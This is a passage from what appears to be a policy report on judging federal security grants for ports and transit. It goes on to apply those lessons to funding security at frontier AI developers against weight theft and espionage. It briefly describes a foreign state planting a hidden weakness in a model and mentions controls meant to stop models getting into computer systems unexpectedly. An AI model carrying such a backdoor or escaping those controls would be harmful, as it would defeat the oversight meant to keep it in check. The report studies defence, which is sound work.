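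The point about alarm is a good reason to use a larger loss in the calculation. Mueller and Stewart already do this to some extent. Their $200 billion figure for the 2001 attacks includes $70 billion to $140 billion in lost economic output, compared with $30 billion in physical damage, though it leaves out the wars that followed. If fear doubles the cost of a $10 billion attack to $20 billion, the required cut halves to about 0.48 points. The point about low individual risk is weaker, because a tiny risk may mean that the spending is in fact extravagant.

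The calculation should also count benefits unrelated to terrorism. A fire boat can put out ordinary fires, and port users in one location told GAO that ferry cameras had helped them track people of interest to the police in several criminal cases. If such benefits were worth $20 million a year, the federal money would have to cut the chance of a $10 billion attack by only 0.75 percentage points.

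Models can also help agencies choose between security measures. The research organization RAND (2007) modeled eight kinds of attack on 11 kinds of location in a generic rail system. It used data on past railway attacks, in which explosives made up 77 percent of the weapons. An agency could use such a model to decide whether to protect its tunnels or its stations first, but the model can't show what grants achieved in a real system.

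### Do attackers go elsewhere?

If a port has a fence, an attacker may choose another target. Researchers call this displacement, and because of it, making a port safer doesn't always make the country safer by the same amount.

Suppose two neighboring terminals each have 20 intrusion attempts a year. One uses a grant to build a fence, and half of the intruders it deters go next door:

| Intrusion attempts per year | Terminal with the fence | Neighbor | Total |
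|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| After | 8 | 26 | 34 |

If a fenced terminal reported 12 fewer intrusion attempts but the total across all sites fell by only 6, then attempts at the other sites rose by 6. The barrier that port users described to GAO could also have sent some intruders elsewhere, and a count at that site alone wouldn't show it.

Displacement also raises the reduction in risk needed for the grants to break even. If half of the attackers deterred from a port did the same damage elsewhere, the grants would have to cut the chance of a $10 billion port attack by 1.9 percentage points rather than 0.95. The effect is smaller if the new target is less valuable. If every deterred attacker switched to a target where the loss would be $2 billion, each switch would still save $8 billion, and the required cut would be about 1.2 percentage points.

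The shift of attacks to other targets should matter most when attackers can see the protection. They can avoid a site with a tall fence, but they are unlikely to choose another port because its police boat is three minutes slower.

The Congressional Research Service (2005) reported in a paper on passenger rail that some critics thought spending billions to protect each group of targets would bring uncertain gains. They thought intelligence and law enforcement could provide more security for less money by reducing the threat to all targets at once. Arresting terrorists does keep them from switching to another target, which a fence can't do. But Mueller and Stewart calculate that the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget would have to prevent about six Boston-sized attacks a year to justify its cost, even if its work reduced the risk by 90 percent. Fences and cameras also offer some protection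 when intelligence fails.

### How could FEMA find out?

FEMA could learn much more by comparing projects that narrowly missed a grant with those that narrowly won one. In 2024 it left 297 qualified port projects without money. Projects just above and just below the cut-off should be similar, while the strongest funded projects and the weakest unfunded ones are too different to compare.

In Los Angeles-Long Beach, for example, a project needed an effectiveness score of 26 to win a grant that year. Reviewers would have seen a project that scored 27 and one that scored 25 as almost equally good. If the funded site became much more secure than the unfunded one over the next few years, the grant would be a likely reason.

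The study could work like this:

1. Before FEMA announces the awards, testers visit sites on both sides of the expected cut-off. They try to get past the guards, break into a computer network, or time how long a boat takes to reach a ferry.
2. FEMA makes the awards as usual.
3. After about three years, when the funded projects are finished, the testers repeat the same tests at all the sites.
4. Researchers compare the change at the funded sites with the change at the others.

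Suppose that before the awards, intruders get in half the time at both the funded and unfunded sites. Three years later, they get in 30 percent of the time at the funded sites and 42 percent at the unfunded ones. The funded sites improved by 20 percentage points and the unfunded ones by 8, so the best estimate of the grants' effect is the difference, 12 points. This comparison also accounts for additionality, because some unfunded applicants will have built their projects anyway.

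FEMA's selection process makes the comparison harder. Each port area that reaches its funding cap has its own cut-off. Officials would need to set the caps before they could see which projects would win, so that they couldn't adjust a cap to fund a favored project. The researchers would have to analyze the 5 percent reserve for lower-risk ports separately, because it funds projects below the national cut-off. They would also learn little about New Orleans and San Francisco, which didn't reach their caps and probably had few projects that narrowly missed funding.

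At the national cut-off, a strong project in a low-risk port area can have the same total score as a very weak one in a high-risk area. Comparing them would be pointless, so researchers would also have to match projects by type and port risk.

A lottery would give cleaner evidence. Within a capped port area, FEMA could fund the clearly strong projects, reject the clearly weak ones and choose at random among those near the funding cutoff. This would still meet the legal requirement to allocate money by risk, because the lottery wouldn't move money between port areas.

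The number of sites is a more serious limit. If 60 projects on each side of the line were suitable and testers made one attempt at each site, they would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in intruders' success rate from 50 to 25 percent. Detecting a drop from 50 to 40 percent would require the 390 tests per group mentioned earlier, which would take six to seven rounds of grants. These figures assume a lottery, and a comparison around a cut-off would need more sites.

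Measuring response times would take fewer tests, because each test gives a number rather than a pass or fail. If times typically varied by about five minutes from place to place, 44 boats in each group would be enough to detect a three-minute improvement. About a fifth of recent port projects involved boats, so 60 projects would include around 12 boat projects, and FEMA could collect enough data in four rounds.

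Neighboring sites can also affect one another. Port users in four locations told GAO that other agencies benefited from one agency's boat. If an unfunded terminal became safer because of its neighbor's new boat, the study would underestimate the value of the grant. Displacement could lead it to overestimate that value. In the example of the two terminals, a comparison of real intrusion attempts would make the fence appear to have prevented 18 a year, when it had prevented 6. Staged intrusions wouldn't reveal displacement, because the testers go where researchers send them. Researchers would therefore need to record real incidents at nearby sites too. They could also compare whole port areas, but there are only 131.

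Unfunded applicants might refuse to take part, since DHS can require only grant recipients to cooperate with an evaluation. FEMA could pay them or make consent a condition of applying. Testers would also have to warn a terminal about any serious weakness they found. If the terminal then fixed it without a grant, the difference between the two groups would shrink, making the grants' effect harder to detect.

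The cost should be manageable. If each test cost $5,000, testing 120 sites twice would cost $1.2 million, a little over 1 percent of the 2026 port budget.

Researchers who study near misses learn about projects near the cut-off, which may be less useful than the best projects. This helps Congress in one respect, because those projects would gain or lose funding if it changed the budget slightly. A study that found no benefit near the cut-off would be a reason to shrink the program, though not necessarily to end it.

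This design wouldn't work for the Transit program in 2026, because every agency on DHS's list can receive money. Earlier rounds had unsuccessful applicants, but officials changed the results by hand, so there was no clear cut-off. A large transit agency could instead choose at random which stations get new cameras first and compare them with the stations still waiting. TSA already has a voluntary program, described by HSToday, in which inspectors assess a transit site, help fix its weaknesses and assess it again. If the inspectors also tested the stations still waiting for cameras, they could separate the effect of the new equipment from other changes across the system.

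## What does this record mean for funding security at AI developers?

Some security researchers want the federal government to help protect developers of the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from theft and sabotage by foreign states. As with ports, much of the harm from a successful attack would fall on people outside the company. But there are only a handful of these developers, and they are far richer than most ports.

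### What would the money protect?

The most obvious target is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models with private weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without paying to develop it, and possibly without the developer's safeguards.

Developers also have research secrets, such as cheaper ways to train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways an adversary could get them. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its secrets are also in documents, chat messages and employees' heads, and a researcher can reveal one in conversation at a conference.

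Stolen training secrets may also stay useful for longer than a stolen model. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival using the latest methods could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing power, so stealing that model would save the rival much less than when it was new. A stolen training method could also help the rival train its next model.

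Spies could also damage a model instead of copying it. Nevo's 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness to exploit in a war. Preventing this means guarding data centers, the chips and software that go into them, and the people with access.

Protecting a model's weights would not stop a competitor from learning from the model's answers. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that US agencies, including the FBI, say Chinese AI companies use the outputs of American models to train their own. If weights become harder to steal, some thieves may switch to this method, much as attackers may move from a fenced port to an unfenced one.

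### How secure are the developers now?

Most of this debate uses a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and estimated which kinds of attackers could use each one, according to a summary with the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

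Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, estimated how long it would take developers to reach the higher levels:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Estimated time to reach |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | – |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | – |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | About 1 year |
| SL4 | Highly sophisticated attackers | 2–3 years |
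| SL5 | The most capable states, making the theft a priority | At least 5 years, with government help |

The estimates for SL3 and SL4 assume that developers pay for the work themselves.

OpenAI and Anthropic were still at or below SL3 in December 2026, according to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, an account of a Financial Times report. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, said they had not fully reached SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter, rates the leading developers slightly higher, broadly at SL3. Because SL3 isn't designed to stop states, the difference matters little for defense against them.

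Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. One of its published security standards, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but covers state-sponsored attackers only if they use broad, untargeted methods.

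The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public cases of stolen weights as of December 2025. This is less reassuring than a decade without a port bombing, because everyone notices a bombing, while copying a file leaves the original in place and the developer may never find out. In April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model isn't the same as copying its weights, but a contractor's access is a fairly ordinary weak point.

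The cost of reaching the higher levels is unclear. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost "tens of billions" of dollars, and even $20 billion would be nearly six times what the Port program has awarded in its history. But that estimate covers whole data centers, which developers are building anyway, so the extra cost of securing them may be much lower.

A grant can pay for shielded rooms, but it can't make up for time lost when security slows research. Rosen said that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks and restricting employees' access, which could slow the development of new models. For research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels to require shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel.

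Delay has risks too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, developers probably won't reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

### Who has proposed sharing the cost?

Gekker and colleagues make the broadest proposal. They suggest direct federal funding for shared security infrastructure, tax incentives, and government contracts that depend on a verified security level. They argue that companies shouldn't pay a disproportionate share of the cost of measures that mainly protect national security. They describe these options in general terms, without a match rate or a budget.

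Their agenda draws on the views of more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere. The experts ranked security partnerships between government and developers sixth for importance, but didn't put them among the ten most cost-effective ideas. They ranked standards for "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, second for cost-effectiveness.

Three of the paper's 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming. They disclosed that the company could profit from the recommendations, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias. The recommendations may still be right, but the conflict of interest is a good reason to want evidence from people who wouldn't profit from them.

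Nevo, who also led the 2024 RAND report, proposes a larger federal role. Agencies would pay for research into secure hardware and software, then build small pilot data centers. If those worked, the government would build and own full-scale SL5 sites and run them with private partners, as it does with its national laboratories. Because the government would own the sites, no company would receive a building at public expense, though the companies that used the sites would still benefit.

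Few detailed proposals seem to exist. Neither of these is for a competitive grant program like the one for ports, with scored applications and a fixed match.

### How do AI developers differ from ports?

| | Ports | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of recipients | 131 port areas, each with several possible applicants | Six companies signed the White House's 2026 safety agreement |
| Wealth | From small police departments to oil companies | Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in one quarter |
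| Security duties | Federal law requires security plans | The White House agreement is voluntary and mostly concerns how models behave |
| Who suffers from a breach | Passengers, workers, neighbors and the regional economy | The developer, and anyone harmed by a thief's use of the model |
| Can testers check the defenses? | Yes, with staged intrusions | Yes, but only governments can fully imitate state attackers |

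Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $185 million a day, based on figures in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in the equivalent of the Port program's entire 2026 budget about every 12 hours. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and has committed to about $895 billion in spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It might struggle to fund a $20 billion secure data center on top of those plans, but it can easily afford a $40 million security project, though a smaller developer might not be able to.

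The White House Accord, which the six companies signed in September 2026, is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that officials were considering whether to give it legal force.

On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for putting it into practice, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. A board committee should also review the company's compliance by then.

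The auditors are meant to monitor model safety, and the controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A company could meet both commitments and still leave its model weights open to copying by a foreign spy. Gekker and colleagues cite section 1627 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, a proposal closer to the ports' legal duties. It covers physical and cyber security, but only for companies that supply AI to the Department of Defense.

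AI developers have no common legal minimum for security, which would make grants to them harder to design. Officials can at least ask whether a port terminal's project goes beyond the security plan that the law requires. Before funding an AI developer's project, they would have to decide what security the company should pay for itself.

### Which lessons carry over?

FEMA's regional risk formula would be of little use. FEMA has to compare 131 port areas, but a program for six AI developers could ask intelligence agencies which developers foreign states are targeting, and how. A formula would probably also measure consequence by something like the value of a company's models, which would send most of the money to the companies that need it least.

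A formula that scored each developer separately would also leave out how much they depend on one another for security. Suppose three developers have equally good models, and a foreign state has a 20 percent chance of stealing each one. If it tries all three independently, it has a 49 percent chance of getting at least one. A grant that cuts the chance of theft at one developer to 5 percent lowers the overall chance to 39 percent, while grants that do the same at all three lower it to 14 percent. When models are this similar, bringing every developer up to a decent standard does more good than making one of them very secure.

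A matching requirement would also screen out fewer weak projects at large AI developers than at ports. Half the cost of a fence may be a serious expense for a small terminal operator, but a company with billions in revenue could pay half the cost of a mediocre project without much thought.

The case for a minimum project score also applies to grants for AI developers. With six possible applicants and a fixed budget, almost any project might win without one, as nearly every project that reached the final scoring did in the third round of port grants. For the minimum to work, Congress would also have to let officials keep unspent money for later years.

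The program would also need a test to screen out ordinary business costs, because the early port grants to companies had none. It could refuse to fund anything up to SL3, since Gekker and colleagues think developers can reach that level with their own money in about a year. They think developers can also pay for SL4 themselves over two to three years, so a grant at that level would need evidence that it speeds up the work.

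For a secure data center, the government should share only the extra cost of security. Suppose an ordinary data center costs $10 billion and a secure one $12 billion. Paying half the cost of the whole building would give the company $6 billion, three times the extra cost. Paying half of the extra cost would give it $1 billion.

Testing should begin before the first payment. FEMA's baseline tool for ports, Port-RAM, is voluntary, but there are so few AI developers that the government could make a first test a condition of every grant.

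Port users struggled to get money to replace old equipment. The problem would be worse at an AI developer, because attackers' methods change quickly and the defenses need constant work. A $40 million system that costs $6 million a year to run and update would need another $30 million over five years. A rich developer can reasonably pay this itself, but it should commit to doing so before it gets the grant.

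Speed would matter more than it did for ports. Transit agencies in the top risk tier waited an average of 20 months for permission to start work with their 2006 grants, longer than the estimated time to reach SL3. Funding would also have to be stable, because reaching SL5 would take at least five years. Gekker and colleagues warn that changes in political leadership could interrupt the work. That worry is realistic, since DHS paused its grant payments in 2025 and later tried to deny New York its transit money for a reason unrelated to risk.

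### A $40 million example

Suppose a developer wants to move its model weights to isolated servers that let only small amounts of data out. The project costs $40 million, and the government pays half. It pays $12 million of its $20 million share as the work proceeds and holds back the other $8 million until independent testers have attacked the system a second time.

Before the work begins, the testers make 20 attempts to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights. They repeat the same attempts after the project is finished. The results might look like this:

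| How the testers start | Attempts in each test | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an employee's stolen login | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Through a supplier's software | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| As an insider with physical access | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **20** | **12** | **4** |

The testers' success rate falls from 60 to 20 percent, which a count of new servers couldn't have shown. The table also shows that most of the improvement came from better defenses against stolen logins, a basic problem that a rich company should have fixed at its own expense.

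Twenty attempts are too few to measure the fall precisely. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 60 percentage points, and the change for insiders could easily be due to chance.

This uncertainty affects the payment. Suppose the company gets the $8 million only if successful attempts fall by at least half, to six or fewer. A project that achieved nothing would meet that target by luck less than 1 percent of the time, but one that halved the testers' true success rate, to 30 percent, would miss it about 39 percent of the time. A fairer rule would pay $1 million for each successful attempt below the first test's total, up to $8 million. In this example, the company would get the full $8 million.

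Holding back $8 million would do little to motivate a company like Anthropic, which takes in about that much every hour. It would mainly protect taxpayers from paying in full for a failure. Making government contracts depend on the result would probably motivate the company more.

A developer could game the tests by postponing routine fixes until after the first test, which would make the project seem to achieve more. Checking the developer's maintenance records would make this harder. The developer could also secure the new servers but leave copies of the weights elsewhere. *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting data centers, mentioned that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops. Testers should be free to target any copy they can find.

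The developer shouldn't choose the testers either. Writing in *Schellman CEO* about the White House Accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assessments, so it has a stake in the answer, but the concern is reasonable. Testers who want to be hired again have a reason to go easy on the client. A public agency could choose and pay them instead.

Private testers also can't carry out every attack a state can, so surviving a commercial test would be weak evidence that a developer had reached SL5. Nevo wants the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers can't reproduce.

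But government testers might not want to explain how they got in, because they may use the same methods against other countries. The developer would then learn that its defenses had failed without learning what to fix. Public reporting would be difficult too. GAO could conceal the identities of 11 port areas by labeling them with letters, but if only one of six companies had a large grant, readers could work out who "Developer A" was. The program could wait until the company had fixed the weaknesses, then publish only the overall success rates.

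By the second test, real attackers will also have better methods. Suppose testers with the latest methods beat the new defenses 45 percent of the time. Compared with 60 percent in the first test, the project looks disappointing. To find out what it really achieved, the developer could keep a working copy of its old system, without the real weights, and let the testers attack that as well:

| Testers' success rate | Old defenses | New defenses |
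|---|---|---|
| Methods from the first test | 60% | 20% |
| Latest methods | 80% | 45% |

When testers used the latest methods, the project cut their success rate by 35 percentage points, not 15. AI developers are easier to evaluate this way than ports, because they can keep a copy of the old system to test, while a port can't preserve its old waterfront. The copy wouldn't reproduce guards or employees' habits, though, and testing would be expensive. Four sets of 20 attempts, at $100,000 per attempt, would cost $8 million, a fifth of the project's cost.

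The grant and the tests would together cost the public $28 million. If there is a 1 percent chance that a capable state makes a serious attempt during the project's lifetime, and a theft would do $10 billion of harm to people outside the company, the project would prevent $35 million in expected harm, which barely justifies the cost. If the chance is 10 percent, it would prevent $350 million. Any of this benefit can be credited to the grant only if the company wouldn't have paid for the project itself, and the tests can't determine whether it would have.

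### Should the government pay at all?

Nevo argues that companies spend too little on security because they would suffer only a fraction of the harm from an attack, and because those that spend heavily fall behind competitors that don't. Gekker and colleagues add that only the government can provide some of what SL5 requires, such as secure sites with classified protections and help against foreign spies. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government must treat developers' security as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to them as a business decision.

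Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that AI developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She didn't rule out public help, but a company legally required to protect its weights has a weaker claim to a subsidy for doing it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares these approaches in an economic model. Audits and fines lead companies to invest more in safety without extra public money, but they reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, at the public's expense. The model covers safety in general, which customers will pay for because unsafe AI systems cost them money. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against spies, so market pressure to prevent theft is probably weaker than in the model.

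Developers are already paying for some security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring people from US intelligence to resist foreign espionage. A grant for work like this could replace money the companies would have spent anyway.

Nevo's point about competition supports uniform rules at least as well as it supports grants, as it did for ports. The weakness of uniform rules is that foreign competitors wouldn't have to follow them.

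The case for public spending is stronger where companies can't buy what they need. Rosen argues that AI developers would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialized government expertise. Providing these or government red teams would cost public money but wouldn't require paying the companies.

Grants also don't address the cost of delay. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, the company takes in nearly $8 billion in six weeks. The delay should cost far less than that, since Anthropic can keep selling its existing models, but even 1 percent of that revenue would be almost four times the $20 million grant in the example. If better security causes similar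 delays, a developer may hesitate to adopt it even when the government offers to pay for half the equipment.
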